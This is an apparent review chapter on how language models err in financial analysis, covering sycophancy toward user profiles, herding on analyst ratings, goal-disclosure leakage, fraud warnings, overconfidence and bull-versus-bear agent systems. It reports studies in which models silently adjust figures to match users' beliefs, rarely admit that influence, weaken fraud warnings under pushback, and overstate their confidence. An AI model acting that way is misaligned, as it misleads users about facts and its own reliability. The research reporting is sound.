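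Asaad and colleagues found that user profiles reduced role effects, but those profiles described only what an investor cared about. The profiles here often include the user's own view of the answer. A second model wrote them, with instructions to make each one realistic and likely to sway an assistant. One describes a senior analyst who has reported AI assistants for calculating Palantir's annual growth as above 18%, and who can approve or reject the firm's AI tools. A model that lowers its figure to please this analyst is sycophantic.

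Another profile describes a user whose team calculates payables days, a measure of how long a company takes to pay its suppliers, with a simpler formula than the one used in the benchmark's answer. The user may want the model to follow the team's convention, so some of the lost accuracy may be legitimate personalization that the scoring counts as error.

The best reply would give both figures and explain why they differ, but the models usually did not acknowledge the profile's influence. On FinanceBench, acknowledgment rates ranged from 23% to 49%. When the Finance Agent models looked up the profile in a memory tool, GPT-5.2 acknowledged its influence in 2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Without that acknowledgment, the user would not know that the number had been adjusted to fit their beliefs.

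When a separate model removed biased preferences from the prompt before the main model read it, scores partly recovered, from 0.24 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.67 for GPT-5.2. No model returned to its original score, partly because technical preferences are hard to distinguish from relevant instructions. Labelling the profile as unreliable worked better than filtering for Claude Opus 4.5, raising its score from 0.55 to 0.83, but did not improve GPT-5 Nano's score.

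### Reading a report that already has a rating

A model can also agree too readily with the rating in an analyst's report, even when there is no user to please. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 reports from Yahoo Finance, each about 4,000 tokens long. The analysts were bullish in 72% of the reports, neutral in 27% and bearish in only 0.3%, or 26 reports. Hu and Zhao attribute this skew to overconfidence and to incentives such as ties to investment banking.

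Each report stated its rating in the first sentence, so the rating was easy to remove or replace. The researchers asked models for their own rating after reading the original report, the report without its first sentence, or the report with a false rating. They counted how often the model's rating matched the analyst's or the false one, and called this the herding score.

That name is misleading for reports without a rating. GPT-5 matched the analyst in 87.4% of them, even though there was no rating to copy. Always answering "bullish" would match 72%. The rest of the report also argues for the analyst's view, so a model persuaded by those arguments will reach the same verdict.

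Models may share the analysts' optimism too. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When none of the three answered "hold" on a stock, all three said buy in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% of cases after a market fall. This shows that models can agree almost completely on buy or sell calls without seeing each other's answers.

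The evidence of herding is the increase in agreement when the model sees a rating. Showing GPT-5 the real rating raised its agreement from 87.4% to 94.6%, which cut disagreement by more than half, from 12.6% to 5.4%.

False ratings allow a clearer test. Each one differed from the analyst's real rating, so a model that ignored it could match it only where the model already disagreed with the analyst. GPT-5 already disagreed on at most 12.6% of reports, yet it matched the false rating on 33.5%. Apart from random variation between answers, the false rating must therefore account for at least 20.9 percentage points of the matches. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other models.

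| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating removed | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Agrees with false rating | Minimum due to false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 21 points |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% | 38 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% | 15 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.0% | 97.1% | 46.0% | 37 points |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 39 points |
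| gemma-7b | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | 0 points |

Altering one sentence in a report of several pages changed a large share of most models' verdicts. The exception was gemma-7b, one of the smaller and older models. It almost always agreed with real ratings but agreed with false ones no more often than chance would explain, as if it accepted a rating only when the rest of the report supported it.

Whether it is wrong to follow a professional's rating depends on how well the rating predicts returns. Hu and Zhao labelled about 30% of shares bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish, according to their later returns. The analysts' ratings matched these labels 33% of the time, which is about the rate expected from ratings with no connection to returns, given how often each rating and each label occurs. The analysts may have had a different time horizon in mind, but on this measure their ratings were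 not worth copying.

The models did little better. Deleting every sentence that contained a strongly opinionated word raised GPT-5's accuracy from 33.6% to 34.2% and GPT-4's from 33.9% to 35.9%. Hu and Zhao note that some models then beat the analysts, but answering "neutral" to every report would have scored 40%, above the average of every model they tested. Removing opinions makes a model's verdict more independent, but these results give little reason to think the verdict becomes accurate.

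### Telling the model what the score is for

A user can influence a score without expressing any view on the company. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o mini read earnings-call transcripts from S&P 500 companies and rate each firm's business sentiment from -1 to +1. In half of the prompts, they added one sentence disclosing that the score would later help predict the company's monthly stock return. The transcript and the rest of the request were identical.

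The researchers sorted companies by score each month and compared the returns of the top and bottom fifths. They did this separately for the months before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ended.

| Period | Purpose not disclosed | Purpose disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 1.069% a month | 1.552% a month |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 2.239% a month | 2.269% a month |

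Disclosing the purpose seemed to improve the scores by almost half a percentage point a month before the cutoff, but not after it. A better reading of the transcripts should have helped in both periods, so the likely explanation is that the training text included what happened to these companies and that mentioning returns led the model to draw on it. The later period covers only 15 months, but a regression also found that the advantage was significantly smaller after the cutoff. The same pattern appeared when the model rated competitive pressure and was told the purpose was to predict earnings.

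Hiding the purpose from the model is hard because earlier messages can reveal it. Asking earlier in the conversation whether sentiment scores predict stock returns had almost the same effect as stating the goal. Telling the model not to rely on later outcomes reduced the bias without eliminating it.

Cao, Jiang and Xu compare this to sycophancy, since in both cases the answer shifts toward what the user seems to want. The practical danger is different because a model influenced by the goal misleads the user about the method rather than about a company. For example, a fund could test its scoring system on past data, see excellent results and find that they disappear in live trading.

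### Enthusiasm for a fraud

In one large experiment, by contrast, pressure from users hardly mattered. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) preregistered its predictions, then ran 3,360 conversations with seven models about twelve investments. Three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legitimate, and six were frauds, including one type that promised 40% a year with no volatility. Some users neutrally asked for an honest assessment, while others were enthusiastic from the start. All pressed the model further in later messages. GPT-4o rated the strength of each warning from 0 to 5.

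Warnings about frauds were marginally stronger for enthusiastic users (averaging 4.64) than for neutral ones (4.57), although Powdthavee had predicted that enthusiasm would weaken them. No model endorsed a fraud in its first reply. Under further pressure, only 9 of 3,350 replies reversed an earlier refusal.

People did worse when they took the adviser's role. Of 1,201 American adults, 13% of those with a neutral client and 14% of those with an enthusiastic client endorsed the fraud they read about. Most scored well on a financial literacy test, but they were not professional advisers.

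Part of the models' advantage comes from endorsing investments less often than people do, even legitimate ones. They endorsed the ordinary funds in 44% of cases, compared with 78% for people, and the risky but legitimate investments in 0.5%, compared with 41%. However, they gave almost no warnings about the ordinary funds, so they were not treating every investment as a fraud.

GPT-4o mini also did worse than the averages would suggest. It gave strong initial warnings, then weakened them by 2.3 points when the user pushed back, while Claude and Gemini strengthened theirs. In one conversation, GPT-4o mini dropped the warning entirely and offered a checklist for going ahead. The company that deploys a model can also affect its warnings through the system prompt. A prompt written to maximize user satisfaction lowered the average warning by 0.44 points, although every reply still contained a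 warning.

### Does clear evidence explain the difference?

Powdthavee suggests that models resist pressure when the signs of fraud are clear, partly because safety training takes priority over pleasing the user. If so, models should be more sycophantic when the evidence is more ambiguous.

Two of the frauds offered mathematically impossible returns, two had a structure that regulators recognize as fraudulent, and two had a record too smooth to be believable. Initial warnings were weaker for the last pair, but user pressure did not weaken them significantly more than it weakened the others, except in GPT-4o mini. Even the subtlest case was a fraud by design, so these cases cannot show what happens when a company's prospects are uncertain.

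In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions and had the user push a particular answer over three further messages. The table shows how often the models had adopted that answer by the end.

| Type of question | User's answer adopted |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where many clues are needed | 29.7% |
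| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The first three rows fit the idea that checking matters. Every puzzle had one correct answer, but some of the user's claims took more work to refute. Models gave in on 35.5% of the harder puzzles they could not solve, but only 3.5% of those they could. When the researchers let two of the models reason at length, both stopped giving in on these puzzles altogether.

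Adoption varies from 8% to 77% across the last three rows, even though the model cannot check the answer in any of them, so a simple split between clear and unclear questions does not explain the difference. Yang and colleagues attribute it to training. Models learn not to invent figures or take sides in politics, but no such rule covers personal choices, where supporting the user is often reasonable anyway.

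The simple explanation also fits the FinanceBench results poorly. Those questions have documented answers, and the models usually got them right without a profile, yet adding one cut accuracy by half or more for several models. Part of the reason may be that the profiles contained specific figures, formulas and objections that a model could mistake for instructions, whereas an enthusiastic investor mostly expresses eagerness.

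Clear evidence therefore helps when the model can check it and the user has not supplied a plausible alternative. Safety training probably adds protection against fraud in particular. A recommendation to buy or sell Calder has few of these advantages, because nobody can look up the answer, the user may offer a respectable argument, and the model may treat the decision as the user's own. To separate these causes, researchers could keep one filing and one user remark fixed and ask how much debt the company has, then how dangerous that debt is, and then whether to buy the shares. They could run this sequence both with and without a reason attached to the remark.

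Sycophantic advice does not always push people further toward their initial leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked about 1,500 people to make decisions such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund and forecasting the S&P 500. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they had not. The effect did not differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks.

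Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect flattery and discount it while still learning from the facts. When an automated system feeds a model's score straight into a portfolio, no reader corrects for flattery.

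## Overconfidence: certainty that exceeds accuracy

An automated fund may also use the model's stated confidence to decide how much to buy, for example by buying twice as many shares at 90% confidence as at 60%. If those percentages are too high, the fund takes more risk than its managers intend, even if it picks good companies.

### Too high or too narrow

One bad forecast isn't enough to tell optimism from overconfidence, but the two look different across a hundred forecasts. Suppose a model predicts that Calder Pumps will grow by 15% next year, with an 80% range of 13% to 17%, and Calder grows by 9%. The whole range may have been too high, or it may have been too narrow for a business with such variable sales.

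If a model is well calibrated, its 80% ranges contain the outcome about 80% of the time. The share that actually do so is called interval coverage:

interval coverage = ranges that contain the outcome ÷ all ranges

Suppose a model gives 80% ranges for the growth of 100 companies, and 55 of the ranges contain the actual figure. Coverage is then 55%, which is 25 percentage points too low. If the misses were independent, a calibrated model's ranges would contain between 72 and 88 of the outcomes about 95% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But a recession could hurt many of the companies at once, so a careful test would cover several years.

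The direction of the misses shows what went wrong. The table gives two ways in which a model could reach 55%.

| | Outcome below the range | Outcome inside | Outcome above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 42 | 55 | 3 |
| Model B | 23 | 55 | 22 |

Both models are overconfident, because their 80% ranges contained the actual value 55% of the time. Model A is also optimistic, and lowering all its ranges might be enough to correct it. Model B leans in neither direction and needs wider ranges.

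Coverage alone is easy to game, since a model that predicted growth between -100% and +1,000% for every company would almost never miss. The interval score therefore penalizes width as well as misses. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, use a version adapted to quantities of very different sizes. In its basic form, the score for a 90% range is:

interval score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the outcome

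The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that Calder's revenue will be between $610 million and $615 million, and the actual figure is $600 million. In millions, the score is the range's width of 5 plus 20 times the distance of 10, or 205. A range from $570 million to $650 million would have scored 80. The multiplier of 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss implied by the model's forecast. With this multiplier, an honest range gets the best score on average.

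For events that either happen or do not, such as a default, the usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a model gives ten events a 90% chance each and six happen, its score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10, or 0.33, so it would have done better by answering 50% every time. Answering 60% every time would have scored 0.24.

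That last forecast is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the six events that happened from the four that did not. A forecaster who could tell them apart would score much better. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so a good score does not prove that a model is well calibrated.

### Forecasting returns from past returns

The most detailed study of these errors in finance is *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* by Chen, Green and colleagues (2025). For each of 1,283 contests that people had already entered on a forecasting website, they gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks by their return the following week.

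GPT-4o put more than ten times as much weight on the latest week as on the week before, compared with about three times for people. Shares that have just risen tend to do slightly worse the following week, so GPT-4o's rankings on average pointed the wrong way. This is over-extrapolation, or projecting a recent trend further than the data justify.

The model also extrapolated when trends did not last. Chen and colleagues simulated some market returns that tended to repeat from month to month and others that tended to reverse. The model put a weight of 6.6 on the latest month for the most persistent series and 5.9 for the series with the strongest reversals. A series that changes direction almost every month should be easy to recognize, even in a record as short as twelve months.

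The researchers gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return and an 80% range. They obtained 485 usable forecasts for dates between 1926 and 2023.

| | GPT-4o's forecasts | Past returns in the prompt | Actual next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 2.0% | 1.38% | 1.12% |
| Average width of the 80% range | 21.1 points | 24.8 points | – |
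| Coverage of the 80% range | 69.3% | 78.0% | – |

GPT-4o was both optimistic and overconfident. Its ranges would have contained the outcome more often if it had copied the 10th and 90th percentiles of the data it was given. It still did much better than the chief financial officers in an earlier survey, whose 80% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time, although the officers were forecasting the whole market.

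GPT-4o's ranges were too low for 19.3% of the outcomes and too high for only 11.4%, although an optimist's forecasts should mostly miss by being too high. The model overestimated the typical return, but individual stocks occasionally make enormous gains, and it set its upper limits too low to include enough of them. Its lower limits were almost right, since 10% of outcomes should fall below an 80% range, so it would have misled someone worried about losses much less than someone hoping for a big winner.

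The gap between the forecasts and the actual returns was not statistically significant in this sample, because a single month's return is so unpredictable, but it was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts. The model was even more optimistic about the long term. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the mean answer was 4.11%. Steady growth at that rate would multiply an investment by about 125 in a decade, compared with about five at the historical rate of 1.38%.

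The chart format could reverse the optimism. GPT-4o's forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher when it was given a bar chart of past returns than when it was given a line chart of prices. With the price chart, its forecasts fell below the historical average. This is a framing effect, since both charts covered the same stocks and months. People in an earlier experiment were instead more optimistic after seeing prices.

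Instructions did little to correct the model's forecasts. In forecasts of the whole market, the most effective prompt, a summary of research on investors' tendency to extrapolate, reduced the weight the model placed on the latest month by about a third. For individual stocks, prompts to avoid human biases or consider the full distribution left the forecasts 0.56 to 0.87 points above the historical average, compared with about 0.6 originally.

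The results on ranges come from GPT-4o alone. The researchers repeated only the market forecasts with o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models' answers correlated so closely with GPT-4o's that agreement among them would have given false assurance. All these models are now old.

### Evidence from newer models

The later paper *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also found that trading agents built on language models extrapolated, basing their expectations mostly on the latest returns. An extra percentage point of recent return raised their forecast for the current period by 0.121 points and their ten-period forecast by 0.608. Returns can vary more over ten periods, so the larger number does not necessarily mean that the agents extrapolated more strongly at long horizons.

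Optimism is less consistent. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) asked models to forecast earnings per share from company filings. On average, the forecasts fell at the 43rd percentile of analysts' forecasts, so the models were slightly less bullish than the professionals, although a forecast can be lower than most analysts' and still be too high. The strongest models beat the median analyst on only 40% to 43% of the earnings reports. Giving models a common starting figure to adjust made their forecasts more like the analysts' but less accurate.

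Language models still give ranges that are too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models 1,000 questions with numerical answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter of the questions concerned business, finance or technology. The models could search older news articles before giving a 90% range.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
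| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Even the best model missed about twice as often as it claimed it would. In the stock-return study, GPT-4o missed only about one and a half times as often as it claimed, but this doesn't mean calibration has got worse, because GPT-4o had years of data showing how much each stock varied. The newer models had to judge for themselves how uncertain a silver shortage or a death toll was. On the same test, newer models generally did better than older models from the same company.

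Specifying the confidence level in the prompt raised the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the answer from 68% to 75%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not improve GPT-5.1's. Coverage was worst for very large numbers. Most models exceeded 80% for answers between 1 and 10 but fell below 65% for answers over 100,000, so ranges for revenue or debt in dollars may be especially unreliable.

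### Training a model not to extrapolate

Further training might remove extrapolation if instructions cannot. In a January 2026 talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Green suggested that an effective remedy would require changing the model itself. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, by training it further on examples of the desired answers. They left the original model's internal values unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones for a few hundred dollars.

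Their first test used artificial series in which the right forecast was known:

next value = ρ × current value + random noise

The best forecast is ρ times the current value, so the current value doesn't help predict the next one when ρ is 0 and is itself the best forecast when ρ is 1. The untrained model overreacted at every level of ρ, most of all at 0, where each one-point increase in its forecast was associated with the outcome falling a further 0.456 points short of the forecast. After training on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecasts, this shortfall was 0.073 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

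The correct forecast for real shares is unknown, so Gao and colleagues trained the model on the returns that followed. They used S&P 500 returns from 2001 to 2011 for training, the next four years to decide when to stop training, and 2016 to 2024 for the test. Before training, an extra percentage point of return in the previous month raised the model's forecast by 0.394 points, but after training it lowered the forecast by 0.120 points. The model had learned that recent winners tend to fall back, and it applied this to years outside its training examples.

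This is a far larger change than any prompt produced in the earlier study. But the new behavior helps only while returns keep reversing. If trends persisted, the trained model would err in the opposite direction. The training also targeted a single forecast rather than a range, so a model can stop chasing trends and still be far too confident in its answer.

An analyst can also correct the ranges using a record of past forecasts. If 55 of a model's 100 ranges contained the outcome, the analyst can work out how much wider the ranges needed to be for 80 to contain it, then widen future ranges by that amount. Conformal prediction formalizes this method. It requires no access to the model's internals, but it can fail when conditions change.

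### How sure models say they are

Outside finance, models also overestimate their chances of being right. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models yes-or-no questions that required reasoning instead of recall. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% (o1) to 60% (GPT-3.5). People answered 66% of the questions correctly and thought they had got 70% right.

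Answers with higher stated confidence were still right more often. But for GPT-4o and o1, a 10% drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 25%, so answers given with 80% confidence were right well under 80% of the time.

Seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but it raised their confidence more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer, and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy, so adding a confidence percentage to a stock recommendation could make readers' judgment worse.

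Those models are also old, but Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, found large differences among newer ones. They asked 15 models 885 questions and compared the answers with those of leading academic economists, whose self-rated confidence averaged 5.78 out of 10.

| Model | Average confidence (out of 10) | Matched the economists' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.49 | 58.9% |
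| GPT-5.2 | 6.74 | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 7.27 | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.04 | 61.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.41 | 45.2% |

Grok 4.1 was the most confident of these models but agreed with the economists least, so comparing models' stated confidence is a poor way to choose between them. The table does not measure calibration exactly, because the economists can be wrong and a rating of 8 out of 10 is not quite an 80% probability. The wording of an answer is no better a guide than stated confidence, since the models chose "strongly agree" only 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists.

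### Confidence under an assigned role

Asaad and colleagues also asked their models for a confidence level, which stayed near 0.7 to 0.8 in every role, even when the role pulled the model's score away from the neutral baseline. The models' separate estimate of the company's risk did change with the role, clustering around 0.6 for the short-seller and the risk manager and 0.4 for the long-only investor.

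Suppose a bull scores Calder at +0.5 and a bear scores it at -0.4, and each is 75% confident. If confidence means the probability that the verdict has the right direction, the two figures cannot both be right, because the probabilities of opposite verdicts cannot add up to 150%. A user who saw only one answer would have no warning of this, since both answers report the same confidence.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used the same arithmetic to test ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model argued an assigned side of a policy question over three rounds and privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. The table gives each debater's average estimate.

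| Opponent | After the opening speech | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy of itself, with the odds stated as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both debaters put their own chance at 75%, their estimates are 50 points too high in total. In 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides put their own chance at 75% or more by the end.

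Exactly half of all debaters win, so calibrated estimates of their chances would average 50%, however the information was divided. When models debated copies of themselves, their final estimates averaged about 25 points too high, which is overconfidence regardless of who a judge would say won. The average can't be excused by the fact that each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, although this might lead two reasonable debaters to both think they were slightly ahead.

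Telling the models their odds greatly reduced overconfidence, but their confidence still rose from the stated 50% to 57.1%, although neither copy had become stronger. Most of the increase came after the second speech, and the rise after the third was not statistically significant. Overconfidence was not universal, since Gemini 2.0 Flash began its debates against itself at 43%. In an earlier study, human college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, and their estimates varied much more.

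The experiment does not show how much of the rise in confidence came from having a side. Every model held a position and wrote speeches for it, and even a neutral author might become more confident after rereading its own arguments. A third copy that read the same transcript without taking part would provide a comparison. The chance of winning a debate also differs from the chance that the position is true, so a bearish model that expects to win might still doubt that the shares will fall.

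Models may have a habitual answer when asked how sure they are. The debaters began at 72.9% confidence against other models, GPT-4o's average confidence in its stock rankings was 0.73, and the fifteen models in the economics study averaged 7.47 out of 10. The tasks and scales have little in common, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But Chen and colleagues found that taking GPT-4o's confidence into account did not make its forecasts more accurate.

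### Forecasting competitions

Language models are not always poorly calibrated. The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, scores people and AI systems on the probabilities they give, so a badly overconfident entrant should fall far behind. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025, and one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Among the 54 entrants who forecast most of the questions, however, the Claude bot was slightly below the middle.

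ForecastBench, which also compares people and machines, shows clearer progress. The same review gives Brier scores for October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The gap had probably closed by July 2026, as indicated by the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

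These results are compatible with the narrow ranges that Qin and Andriushchenko found. The Metaculus bots are built for forecasting, and successful bots often combine several forecasts, which tends to make the result less extreme. A single model answering a single prompt has neither advantage. Estimating the probability of a defined event may also be easier than judging the range in which an unknown number could fall.

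Some ForecastBench questions also come with a prediction market's current price, which is already a probability. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A model could therefore look well calibrated by copying the market. Someone asking a model whether Calder will default on its $400 million of debt will rarely have such a price to give it.

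## Whether pairing an optimist with a pessimist corrects the bias

If a bullish role raises a model's score and a bearish role lowers it, an obvious remedy is to run both and let another model decide between them. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *TradingAgents*, built the best-known system of this kind, a simulated trading firm staffed by language models. Each decision passes through five stages:

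1. Four analysts study the company's accounts, the news, the mood on social media and the pattern of past prices. Each writes a report.
2. A bullish and a bearish researcher draw on these reports and debate for several rounds. A facilitator reads the debate, picks the view that prevailed and records it.
3. A trader uses the reports and the outcome of the debate to decide what to buy or sell, when and how much.
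4. Three risk managers, one bold, one neutral and one cautious, discuss the trade and adjust it.
5. A fund manager approves the final version and carries it out.

In a simulation of January to March 2024, Xiao and colleagues' system gained 26.6% on Apple, 24.4% on Google and 23.2% on Amazon. Holding the same shares would have returned -5.2%, 7.8% and 17.1%. The researchers conclude that debate between agents significantly improves trading, but they compared their system with buy-and-hold and four mechanical trading rules, none of which uses a language model. The gains could equally have come from the system's analyst agents, its risk-management agents or luck. Three shares over three months are very little evidence, and the Sharpe ratio on Apple was so high (8.21, where 3 counts as excellent) that the researchers checked the trades.

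Later systems moved away from the bull and the bear. *AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025), a project at the asset manager BlackRock, used three specialists, one reading company filings, another news, and the third prices and trading volumes. If their verdicts differ, they take turns speaking until they agree. In one example, they weighed the software company Zscaler's market leadership and rising share price against its losses and share sales by insiders, and agreed unanimously to sell.

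The researchers had the specialists choose from 15 technology stocks and followed the resulting portfolios for four months. When the prompt described a risk-neutral investor, the group's portfolio beat those of the filings and price specialists working alone. But the group had all three kinds of data and each specialist had only one, so the improvement may have come from the extra information rather than the discussion.

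Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, removed the conversation. Two analysts fill in structured reports, and fixed rules turn these into a portfolio of shares that have recently done well. From March to August 2026, the system's simulated account gained 34.5%, compared with 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, but its drawdown was much deeper (26.8% against 6.3%).

The account ran on its fallback rules throughout that period, with no analysis from the language models. A trading system can evidently beat the market for months while its models contribute nothing, so a high return is poor evidence that a debate inside the system works.

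### What pairing is supposed to do

The case for pairing an optimist with a pessimist depends on three claims. The first is that each finds facts the other misses. The second is that their biases are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The third is that the judge, whether a facilitator, a trader or a person, weighs the arguments by the evidence behind them.

A system does not always need to meet all three conditions. If it averages the two scores, it needs no judge, but the optimist's and pessimist's biases have to cancel. If it picks a winner, as the facilitator in TradingAgents does, only one side's view goes forward, so the biases do not cancel and the quality of the decision depends heavily on the judge.

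### Finding different facts

Roles find different facts when each runs its own search. In the filings study, Asaad and colleagues measured the overlap between the passages retrieved for different roles, dividing the number of passages in both sets by the number in either. The typical figure was 0.66, so two roles typically shared about six of their eight passages. The other two can matter a great deal, as on the Coca-Cola filing, where a long-only partner would have supplied the passage about the company's cash that the short-seller's search missed.

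TradingAgents gets less of this benefit because its bull and bear both work from the reports of the same four analysts, who have no bullish or bearish role. The debate between bull and bear can change which facts get attention, but it cannot recover a fact that all four analysts left out.

Research on people suggests that one analyst can correct much of the bias that a pair with opposing views would. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to judge studies of whether it deters murder. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but it helped to ask them to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had pointed the other way.

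Listing the weaknesses in their own case helped the mock litigants, and Bhalla and Gligorić found that worked examples of considering the opposite made most language models far less sycophantic. Requiring a single neutral model to state the best evidence on each side might therefore provide most of the benefit of a pair, much as balanced prompts reduce framing effects.

Another weakness of appointing a devil's advocate is that the person argues against the group's view only because the role requires it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when a member only played devil's advocate.

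Like an appointed advocate, a model assigned the bearish role would object to any company, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects to this one. The judge can learn only from the specific objections, and has to check them against the documents.

### Opposite roles need not cancel

Averaging a bull's score with a bear's leaves half the sum of their role effects:

remaining bias = (bull's role effect + bear's role effect) ÷ 2

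This is zero only if the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign. The table applies the formula to the role effects Asaad and colleagues measured when every role read identical passages.

| Model | Long-only | Short-seller | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.14 | -0.20 | -0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.07 | -0.33 | -0.13 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.08 | -0.38 | -0.15 |
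| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | -0.43 | -0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.17 | -0.72 | -0.28 |

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the effects of the long-only investor and short-seller roles nearly cancel. With Llama-3.1-8B, the pair's average is 0.28 below the neutral baseline, because the short-seller role shifts the conclusion more than four times as far as the long-only role does. The pair's average is below the baseline for eleven of the twelve models, and the mean difference across all twelve is about -0.10.

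For nine of the models, this remaining bias is larger than the long-only investor's effect alone, so adding a pessimist to balance the optimist would have moved the result further from the neutral baseline.

Weighting the two scores unequally could correct the average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weights would need to be about 81% for the bull and 19% for the bear. But calculating those weights requires the neutral scores, which could be used directly instead.

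A role's label also doesn't reliably predict whether it will make the model more optimistic or more pessimistic. In gemma-4-E4B, the risk manager role raised scores by 0.12 on identical passages, while the long-only investor role lowered them by 0.03, so a developer who paired them as pessimist and optimist would have had the two reversed.

Even when the biases of an optimistic and a pessimistic role cancel on average, the pair's combined score can still be skewed for a particular company. On identical passages from the Coca-Cola filing, the long-only investor role gave a score of +0.20 and the short-seller role gave -0.30. Their average was -0.05, or mildly bad news. With no role and no user profile, the score was at least +0.10, or mildly good news.

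### Errors that both sides share

So far the target has been the neutral baseline, which may itself be wrong. The invented company Calder Pumps had a neutral score of +0.1, a bull's score of +0.5 and a bear's score of -0.4. The two roles average +0.05, which is close to the neutral score. But if the model underestimates the danger of Calder's debt and the right score is -0.2, the average is 0.25 too high. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but an upward bias in the underlying model raises both scores and so remains in the average.

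Zhang provides evidence on how well using models from different companies avoids this problem. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily calls on 24 large stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock, they nearly always agreed on "buy".

The models were also wrong together. Zhang counted a call as correct if the share moved the right way over roughly the next month, and found an average correlation of 0.96 between the models' errors. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 would mean that they always fail together. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

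effective number of voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × error correlation)

With a correlation of 0.96, three models have the weight of 3 ÷ 2.92, or 1.03, voters. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, since the general version of the formula gives a hundred of them the weight of 1.04 voters.

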